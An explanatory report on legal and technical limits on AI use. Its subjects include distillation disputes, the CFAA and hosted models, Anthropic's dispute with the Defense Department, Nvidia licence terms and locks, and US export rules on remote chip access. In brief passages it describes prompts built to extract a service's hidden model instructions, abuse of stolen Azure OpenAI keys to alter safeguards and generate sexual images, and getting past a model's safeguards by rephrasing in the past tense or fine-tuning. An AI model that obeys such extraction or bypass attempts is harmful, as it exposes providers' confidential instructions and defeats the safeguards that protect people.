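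Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and legitimate, and distils its own models to make cheaper ones, but it objects to competitors who use false accounts to do it. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

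Fortune (2026) said Anthropic alleged violations of "corporate law", but Anthropic's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. The post lists countermeasures, including better detection, information-sharing, stricter checks on new accounts and ways of making Claude's output less useful for training, but does not mention a lawsuit. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the following month that the company had no plans to sue. No large developer appears to have sued over distillation since.

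A developer would find it difficult to sue a laboratory for distilling its model. The reseller may have accepted the terms of service instead of the laboratory, and copyright law might override the contract claim. The developer would have to reveal how it detects distillation, and then either persuade a Chinese court to enforce an American judgment or bring the case in China. The unfair-competition law that helped Douyin might help Anthropic less, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

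### When breaking the terms breaks the law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US statute against hacking. It forbids people to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by going beyond the access they have. It is a criminal law, but a company can also sue under it, usually only if the company has lost at least $5,000 within a year. Its advantages over a contract, for a provider, are that it applies to people who never agreed to any terms and that copyright law does not preempt it, because it is also federal law.

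The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) makes it very unlikely that providers could enforce their whole acceptable use policy by treating every breach as unauthorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use, though not for that purpose. The Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that using permitted parts for an improper purpose does not count. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the statute would otherwise make criminals of millions of people who break computer-use policies, such as an employee who sends a personal email from work. The Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether that takes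 a technical barrier.

A customer who uses a valid account to write propaganda has therefore probably broken only the contract. Continuing to use the service after the provider has revoked access may also violate the CFAA. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had given their passwords to a company that gathered their data from the site. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that the company violated the CFAA by continuing after it received a cease-and-desist letter (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

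A cease-and-desist letter probably doesn't make further access to a public website a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). LinkedIn sent one to hiQ, which was copying public profiles, but in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the CFAA probably didn't apply, because nobody needs authorisation to read a public page. Most hosted models require an account, so their providers have a stronger claim than LinkedIn had, although a chatbot that people can use without logging in is closer to a public page.

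The Ninth Circuit's latest ruling concerns an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued, complaining that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if customers had.

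The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August, concluding that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents under the statute. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling on the ground that customers, not Perplexity, operate the browser. That distinction may also reconcile the ruling with *Power Ventures*, where the company itself collected the data. The judges sent the case back for further proceedings (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

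Applied to a hosted model, these rulings suggest roughly the following results in the Ninth Circuit.

| What happens | Breach of the terms? | Violation of the CFAA? |
|---|---|---|
| A paying customer uses the model for disinformation | Yes | Probably not |
| The provider bans the customer and sends a letter, and the customer returns under a false name | Yes | Probably |
| A stranger uses a customer's stolen password | Only if the stranger agreed to the terms | Yes |
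| A customer lets another company's AI agent use the account, which the terms forbid | Yes, by the customer | Probably not by the agent's maker |

The second row most closely matches the distillation campaigns. A laboratory that kept sending prompts after a ban couldn't rely on the Perplexity ruling, because its own staff would be the users. If it had only bought access from a reseller, the provider would have to show that the laboratory knew it was unwelcome. The provider's refusal to sell to China would help prove this. The CFAA therefore helps a provider keep people out but does little to control what authorised customers do.

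### Lawsuits over hosted AI

Henderson and Lemley found that no model creator had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms, but at about the time they were writing, two companies went to court over hosted AI.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that the group had used paying customers' access keys to get into its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group altered the service's capabilities and resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. The judge let Microsoft seize a website that it considered central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February 2025, Microsoft filed an amended complaint against people in Iran, the United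 Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) reports. The final outcome is unconfirmed.

This hardly contradicts Henderson and Lemley. OpenAI had created the models and Microsoft was hosting them. Microsoft said its terms of use prohibited the activity, but its complaint relied mainly on other law, including the CFAA, trademark law and the statute on technical locks. People who break in with somebody else's key haven't necessarily agreed to any terms. The case does show that a court can add to account enforcement, since Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys itself but needed a judge's order to take over a website it didn't run.

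The second lawsuit is a better counterexample. OpenEvidence, whose AI service answers doctors' medical questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts in February 2025. It alleged that someone at Pathway had used a doctor's identification number to get past the sign-up check and asked questions designed to reveal the hidden instructions that OpenEvidence gives its model. Its claims included breach of contract, theft of trade secrets and violation of the CFAA, and it asked for damages and an injunction. The outcome of this case is also unconfirmed.

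OpenEvidence may not count as a "model creator", since its complaint centred on the instructions rather than the model. Even so, an AI company has now sued a rival for breaking the terms of a hosted service. Henderson and Lemley's statement still appears to hold for the largest developers and for terms this dispute didn't involve, such as bans on weapons work or disinformation.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

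A provider has more control over a customer when it operates the machines that run the model, and when the customer needs the provider more than the provider needs the customer. Anthropic had neither advantage in its dispute with the US Defense Department.

From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms for this work were looser than the commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without a human decision).

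Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down the model once it was in use. A monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. Its control was closer to what Meta has over a downloaded copy of Llama than to what a company has over a model it monitors on its own servers. Anthropic had to rely on the customer's word and on whatever it happened to hear. An Anthropic executive did ask a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The department later gave this as a reason for distrust, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company had no objection to that use.

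In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

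On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

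After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all. The department then applied the label under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge one use of it in San Francisco and the other in Washington. The courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
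|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Blocked the government's measures for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the label under the other statute |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the label and the wider bans |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the label under the other statute, by two votes to one |

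Lin accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked. But she found that it had violated the First Amendment by going much further to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a military system. The department had continued to negotiate after applying the label, and on 4 March one of its senior officials wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

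The majority in Washington considered the label reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down in the middle of an operation. This doesn't fit well with the finding that Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off. It makes more sense as a worry about training, since a model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. At the May hearing, Katsas had said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the label "a spectacular overreach".

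Neither case is finished. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against the March injunction in California was still open in October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

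The department's best argument is that a supplier shouldn't control military decisions. A lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, said that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A senior official said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had told the department to call it in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a company during an attack. The argument is weaker against a fixed ban that the customer knows about before it buys, since the customer can then choose another product.

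No court has ordered Anthropic to drop its restrictions or the department to accept them. The outcome so far has depended mostly on bargaining power. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Few smaller developers could risk such a loss to keep two clauses.

*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill before Congress in July contained a provision to stop the government from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Such a law would make refusal less risky, but the department could still buy from another company. MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, and Lin's ruling does not require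 it to return.

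## Chip sellers' licence terms and technical locks

Selling a chip ends the maker's patent rights in it, but the maker can still restrict the buyer through software. An Nvidia graphics card needs a driver and firmware, the low-level software that runs on the card. Most AI work on the card also needs CUDA, Nvidia's set of tools for programming its chips. Nvidia sells the card but only licenses this software.

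Licensing the driver largely avoids the privity problem that developers of open-weight models face. Somebody who buys a used card gets the chip from its last owner but normally gets the driver from Nvidia, on Nvidia's terms. Nvidia's copyright is also much safer than any copyright in model weights, because people wrote the driver.

Driver updates strengthen Nvidia's position because each new version can carry new licence terms. A new card generally doesn't work with a driver several years older, and security fixes also come in new versions. Volunteers have written their own Linux driver, and Nvidia has published part of its own as open source since 2022. These are only partial alternatives, because CUDA depends on parts that remain closed and recent cards accept some firmware only if it has Nvidia's digital signature.

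### The ban on data-centre use

Nvidia originally kept its gaming cards out of scientific computing by making them slow at double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64 bits for each number. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) compares a $699 GeForce GTX 1080 Ti with a Tesla V100 for data centres, which cost over $9,000. The V100 did about 7 trillion double-precision calculations a second, compared with 0.355 trillion for the gaming card. This difference mattered less as machine learning spread, because machine learning works well with less precise numbers. According to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*, customers began filling data centres with the cheaper cards.

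Around the end of 2017, Nvidia changed its GeForce driver licence to prohibit "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. The company said the cards were not designed for the heat and round-the-clock work of a data centre. Many people instead saw the change as a way to make customers buy its more expensive cards, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. Nvidia's explanation is hard to accept in full because the exception allows cryptocurrency mining, which also runs cards hard day and night.

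A technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that much of the facility's data didn't need double precision, and called the legal threat to researchers "frankly disgusting". Nvidia replied that it did not intend to prohibit research that didn't "operate at data center scale". A university couldn't safely rely on that assurance today, because Nvidia's current driver licence contains no research exception and supersedes earlier communications between the parties.

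The current licence has also dropped the blockchain exception. It allows GeForce software only on GeForce or Titan cards that the user owns, and also forbids using the driver to provide commercial hosting services. Any breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must destroy every copy. The data-centre clause withholds permission, as Meta's European clause does, so a company that copies the driver onto a hundred servers is probably infringing Nvidia's copyright as well as breaking a contract.

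However, the licence doesn't define "datacenter". Lambda, which sells AI computers, doubts in *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* that the ban covers a small rack in an office server room. Nvidia told The Register that data centres are typically larger installations, often with racks of servers, where many users have access to graphics chips that are always on. Courts often read an unclear term against the company that wrote it, which would help a customer with an unusual installation but not an ordinary cloud provider.

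The ban has not stopped data centres from using GeForce cards. Cloud marketplaces such as RunPod and Vast.ai openly rent the cards out by the hour, including some housed in data centres. Nvidia may have given some operators permission privately, so a public listing doesn't prove a breach. In 2018 Nvidia said that when it learned of an unlicensed use, it would ask the user about the reasons and look for another way to meet the user's needs. It told anyone planning such a use to contact its enterprise sales team. It is unclear how often Nvidia has gone further.

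The clause probably has most effect on companies that need Nvidia's goodwill. The Register pointed out that it hurt server makers such as Dell and HPE, which might otherwise have sold cheap machines full of GeForce cards. They could hardly sell such machines in secret, and they depend on Nvidia for later generations of chips. A small company with twenty second-hand cards has less to lose by breaking the clause.

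### Running CUDA programs on other chips

Nvidia's compiler turns software written with CUDA into instructions for Nvidia's chips. There are two main ways to run that software on a chip from a rival such as AMD. A programmer who has the source code can convert it and compile it again with the rival's tools. A user who has only the finished program needs a translation layer, which converts the program's instructions for the other chip.

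Nvidia's *EULA* (2025), the licence for CUDA 13.0, bars users from reverse engineering the toolkit's output to translate it for "a non-NVIDIA platform". It also allows use of the toolkit only to develop applications for systems with Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024), the translation ban had been in the online licence since 2021, and Nvidia later added it to the files that users install, starting with CUDA 11.6. Tom's Hardware says that converting and recompiling source code is still "perfectly legal".

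The translation ban resembles OpenAI's ban on training rival models with ChatGPT's answers. Under the CUDA licence, programmers own the applications they write, but Nvidia restricts what they may do with the compiled versions. Nvidia has a somewhat better claim than OpenAI, because a compiled program may contain parts of Nvidia's software libraries. But someone who buys the program may never have accepted the licence. Nvidia tries to reach such buyers by requiring programmers to distribute their applications on terms consistent with its own and to report any misuse they know about.

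Copyright law gives companies a fair amount of freedom to make compatible products. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the Ninth Circuit considered a program that let people play PlayStation games on a Mac. Connectix had repeatedly copied and disassembled the console's built-in software to learn how it worked, but its finished product contained none of Sony's code. The court held that this copying was fair use. The maker of a translation layer could argue the same if it copied Nvidia's code only to learn how it works. The argument would be weaker if the product kept adapted pieces of Nvidia's libraries.

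A contract may still forbid what copyright law allows. The Federal Circuit enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering in *Bowers*. But Henderson and Lemley note that in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit held that copyright law preempted a state law enforcing such bans on decompiling software. The CUDA licence sends disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, so neither ruling would bind the judge.

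The law is clearer in the European Union, where the software directive lets a lawful user decompile a program when this is indispensable for making independently written software work with it. Contract terms that take away this right are void. The right protects an engineer who studies CUDA programs to build a translator, but it may not cover translating a whole program every time somebody runs it, because its purpose is to let people learn how programs connect.

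The best-known translation layer, ZLUDA, has struggled mainly for lack of money. The programmer Andrzej Janik started it in 2020 for Intel's chips and later adapted it for AMD's with AMD's funding. Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* reports that AMD stopped paying in 2024 and made Janik rebuild the code it had paid for. Another sponsor then funded the project but has since withdrawn. Janik still publishes ZLUDA and calls it a "weekend project".

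Competition law could restrict Nvidia more than the defence of copyright misuse does, because a competition authority can act on its own initiative. In July 2026 the French authority said it was close to finishing its Nvidia investigation. The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* names the industry's reliance on CUDA as one of two central issues, although PYMNTS points out that the authority has not published its specific allegations.

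France's competition authority can fine a company that abuses a dominant position up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and order it to change its conduct. But the end of an investigation doesn't mean that sanctions will follow, as Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end* notes. Nvidia says it competes on the merits of its technology. Programmers may choose CUDA because it is good, so their reliance on it doesn't by itself show abuse. A licence term that blocks rivals' translation tools would be better evidence of abuse.

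The US Justice Department is also investigating Nvidia. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reports that the department is reviewing the company's acquisition of the model-sharing site and continuing a years-long antitrust investigation into its broader practices.

### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia built a use restriction into the product itself. People were buying large numbers of graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid users to perform repetitive calculations, and gamers struggled to find cards. The GeForce RTX 3060, released that February, had a limiter that detected specific features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by about half. Games still ran at full speed. Nvidia also launched a separate line of mining cards without display outputs, so miners couldn't later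 resell them to gamers.

The limiter relied on checks between the driver, the chip and the firmware. Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. In May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made cards in several other GeForce models. By late summer, mining software could run those cards at about 70 percent of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed.

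Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia released a driver without the limit the following month. The limiter had worked as intended for about three months on the later cards and partly for most of another year. Even a partial limit reduced a miner's income, but cards kept selling far above their list prices for the rest of 2021, so the limiter didn't solve the shortage.

Nvidia said it would not limit cards it had already sold. An update that added the limiter to those cards would have been legally risky, because their owners had paid for full performance. In 2018, for example, HP agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle claims over a printer update that blocked other companies' ink cartridges.

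### The law against breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, forbids breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. It also forbids selling tools for doing so. For locks that prevent copying but not access, it forbids only selling the tools. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each violation, without proof of loss.

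Nearly every modern machine contains a program, and copyright protects programs. Manufacturers therefore tried to use section 1201 against companies that made compatible parts. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the lock was a microchip on Lexmark's discounted toner cartridges, and the printer worked only if the cartridge passed an electronic check. This was an earlier version of the scheme that later reached the Supreme Court. Static Control sold replacement chips that passed the check, so that other companies could refill the cartridges.

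Lexmark argued that the check controlled access to the copyrighted program inside the printer. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because the check stopped people from using the printer, but anyone who bought one could still read the program directly from its memory. The court also doubted that copyright protected the program on the cartridge's chip, a program of no more than 55 bytes.

Chamberlain sold garage door openers that responded to a changing radio code, and Skylink sold a universal remote control that could operate them without using that code. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain sued under section 1201 because the opener contained copyrighted software. The Federal Circuit ruled against Chamberlain because homeowners were entitled to use the software in an opener they had bought, and section 1201 applied only where the access had a reasonable connection with copyright infringement.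 The judges reasoned that otherwise any manufacturer could put a little copyrighted text or code behind a trivial lock and stop customers from using competing accessories.

The Ninth Circuit later rejected that requirement in *MDY*, the case about *World of Warcraft* bots, and held that breaking an access lock can violate section 1201 even if nobody infringes copyright. Blizzard used a program called Warden to detect bots and disconnect them from its servers. The court decided that Warden controlled access to the live game world, a copyrighted work that players could reach only through those servers, but not to the game's code, because players already had that on their own computers.

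Section 1201 would therefore have done little to protect Nvidia's mining limiter in any of these courts, because the limiter slowed a calculation and did not block access to a copyrighted work. Nvidia could still sue a user for breach of contract, since its driver licence now forbids bypassing "any technical limitation" in the software. It would have a better claim under section 1201 against somebody who broke the encryption on its firmware to read it.

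A chip maker could try to use *MDY* by encrypting essential firmware and unlocking it only for approved uses. The firmware would be a copyrighted work behind a real lock. A judge following *Chamberlain* would probably see this as the trick the Federal Circuit warned about, but the Ninth Circuit might protect the lock.

Section 1201 probably doesn't protect an AI model's built-in safeguards either. Henderson and Lemley consider the argument that training a model not to reproduce copyrighted texts puts a lock on the texts stored inside it. They doubt that such training counts as a lock, because users can get past it by rephrasing a request in the past tense or by training the model further with the developer's own tools. A developer making this argument would also have to admit that its model stores other people's works. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing these safeguards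 did not breach section 1201, so researchers needed no exemption.

### What makes a restriction hold

Nvidia has used several kinds of restriction to separate its customers, and they depend on different things.

| Restriction | How Nvidia detects the forbidden use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow double-precision arithmetic in gaming cards | It doesn't need to, because the limit affects everyone | Machine learning doesn't need double precision |
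| Data-centre clause in the driver licence | Staff notice it or somebody reports it | Many users are hard to find |
| Mining limiter | The card and driver recognise the calculation | Software can defeat the check |
| Licence server for virtual graphics cards | Software checks for a paid licence | The check doesn't show the purpose of the work |

The licence server supports Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one card. Nvidia describes the server as software enforcement of the licence. Under the May 2026 agreement, Nvidia similarly licenses its enterprise software for a limited term in return for fees. A customer who continues to need the software must renew the licence, which gives Nvidia regular opportunities to refuse renewal or change the terms.

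A technical lock works without a lawsuit, even on people who have never read the licence. But it can restrict only uses that a machine can detect. Ethereum mining was easy to detect because millions of miners ran the same distinctive calculation. A ban on military use would be much harder to build into a chip, since recognising a tank involves almost the same arithmetic as recognising a parked car. A chip can more plausibly check its own location, which is why proposals for enforcing export controls often focus on location.

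A licence can forbid any use that its terms can define, including military use. To enforce it, the seller has to detect a breach, identify the user and have a threat that the user takes seriously, such as refusing to supply next year's chips.

Updates help sellers enforce both licence terms and technical locks, but only if users want the updates. Miners could stay on an older driver when it suited them better, while gamers usually wanted the latest one for new games. A drone maker that already has a working driver can keep using it on machines that stay offline.

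## Export controls that follow the chip

Nvidia can do little about a drone maker whose machines stay offline, but that drone maker may still be breaking US export law. Some chips need a government licence to cross a border, change hands abroad or be put to certain new uses. Whoever moves, transfers or repurposes the chip must get the licence, even if they bought it third-hand and never agreed to any terms. The government can still control where a chip goes after it is sold, even though the sale ends the maker's patent rights in it.

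Only the government can enforce the export rules, and it does so for its own purposes. A chip maker can't sue anyone under them. The rules also don't stop a company in Texas from building armed drones for the US Army, even if the chip maker objects.

### What "subject to the EAR" means

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, is of US origin (wherever it is now), or is foreign-made but has a strong enough link to US technology. Most such items can go to most countries without a licence. Whether a particular shipment needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

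US export controls can apply to foreign-made goods in two ways. The goods may contain more than a minimal share of controlled US parts, usually 25 percent by value. Or they may fall under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made with US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on US equipment. This rule matters a great deal for AI chips because factories in Taiwan use American tools to make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more foreign direct product rules and clarified its controls on software keys, the codes that unlock a product for use.

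The regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, and it can happen without the chip being moved.

End-user rules restrict who may receive an item. The best-known example is the Entity List, which names organisations that can't get specified US goods without a licence. End-use rules restrict what the recipient does with the item, such as using it in work for a foreign military intelligence agency. These rules often apply only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the use, which includes being aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge from a supplier's deliberate failure to ask.

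A company on the Entity List can try to buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025). Six weeks later, the United States suspended the extension for a year in return for China suspending new controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, and what happened after that is unconfirmed.

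Another rule, General Prohibition Ten, comes closest to a servitude on goods. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated the regulations, or is about to, in connection with that item. A repair shop in Shenzhen that knowingly services a smuggled chip therefore commits its own violation. The shop can't defend itself, as the buyer of a used toner cartridge could, by arguing that the original seller has already been paid.

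A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, and BIS can bar a company from receiving US goods. The repair shop may never face these penalties if it stays out of reach of American courts, but a company that needs American technology has more to fear.

### Licensed sales to China

The government can attach use restrictions of its own when it grants an export licence. Breaking a condition of the licence violates the regulations, so the government doesn't have to prove that a contract existed or that a sale was lost.

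Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay below the limits that BIS set in 2023 for sales to China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The government changed course in July. In August it emerged that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from licensed H20 sales in China. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

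Nvidia sold few H20s under it. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, with 25 percent going to the government. The January 2026 rule that followed provides for case-by-case review of applications for chips in that performance range. As printed in the Federal Register (2026), its conditions include these:

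- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- The recipient must check its customers rigorously and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties.
- The sale must not breach the existing rules on end users and end uses, including those on military work.
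- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The applicant must also list remote users that are located in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or whose parent company is headquartered there, according to the Federal Register.

The volume limit is easy to check from sales records. If Nvidia ships 600,000 of a chip to American users, it may ship up to 300,000 to China. The customer checks are much weaker, because the Chinese buyer carries them out and US officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China. A buyer that let a military laboratory log in would breach the conditions, but BIS would probably hear of it only from an informant.

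The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25 percent. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and a January 2026 proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including H200s bound for other countries. Collecting the money as an import duty avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to an export tax.

In February 2026, Nvidia said that the US government had approved small amounts of H200 chips for Chinese customers, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow them in. The volume of any later sales is unconfirmed.

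### Why renting fell outside the rules

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips that they couldn't buy. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a calculation but not the machine. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners used on a US server without downloading it.

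There were limited exceptions. BIS warned in May 2025 that a licence might be needed if a supplier knew that chips would train a model for Chinese military intelligence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, went further by controlling the export of some model weights. Under that rule, a cloud provider could be aiding a violation if its customer trained a controlled model and sent it abroad without a licence (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

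The controls did not cover ordinary commercial renting until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.

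The rule keeps much of the old opinion, because it still controls the chip and treats the rental as a use of it. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s.

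Computing power counts towards the limit whether it is in one data centre or several linked ones that share work. A developer could try to stay below the limit by renting 500 H200s from each of five unconnected operators. That might be enough to answer customers' questions, but it would be much less useful for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites could make them count as linked data centres.

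The rule also covers changes of use after the original export. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that starts with local customers and later crosses the threshold for Chinese ones needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original sale. The rule still applies if the chip is put into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply. One large exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or a social media app shows its users.

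*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) gives data centres that already served such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS is relying largely on operators' need for more American chips to make them comply. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, and an operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion would have good reason to contest them.

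### A thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose a US company sells 1,000 H200s to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor, which rents all of them to a Chinese developer to train a chatbot. Neither the data centre nor the developer is on a restricted list, and the developer does no military work. The chips' combined TPP of about 15.8 million is above the threshold.

| | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
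|---|---|---|
| Seller | Generally needed no licence | Needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, and also if it knows about the planned rental |
| Data centre that owns the chips | Could rent them out, but needed a licence to send them to China or sell them to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Needs a licence before it provides this much computing power to the developer |
| Developer that rents them | Needed no licence | Has no separate duty to apply for one, but may be liable if it knowingly uses chips supplied in violation of the rules |

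Even before November, the seller would have needed a licence if a Chinese group had owned the data centre. That requirement dates from November 2023 and applies wherever the buyer is located. The rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether it was still in force (Crowell & Moring, 2026), but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it was (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). Before the new rule, the outcome therefore depended on who owned the chips in the data centre, and the developer could avoid the requirement by renting them from someone else.

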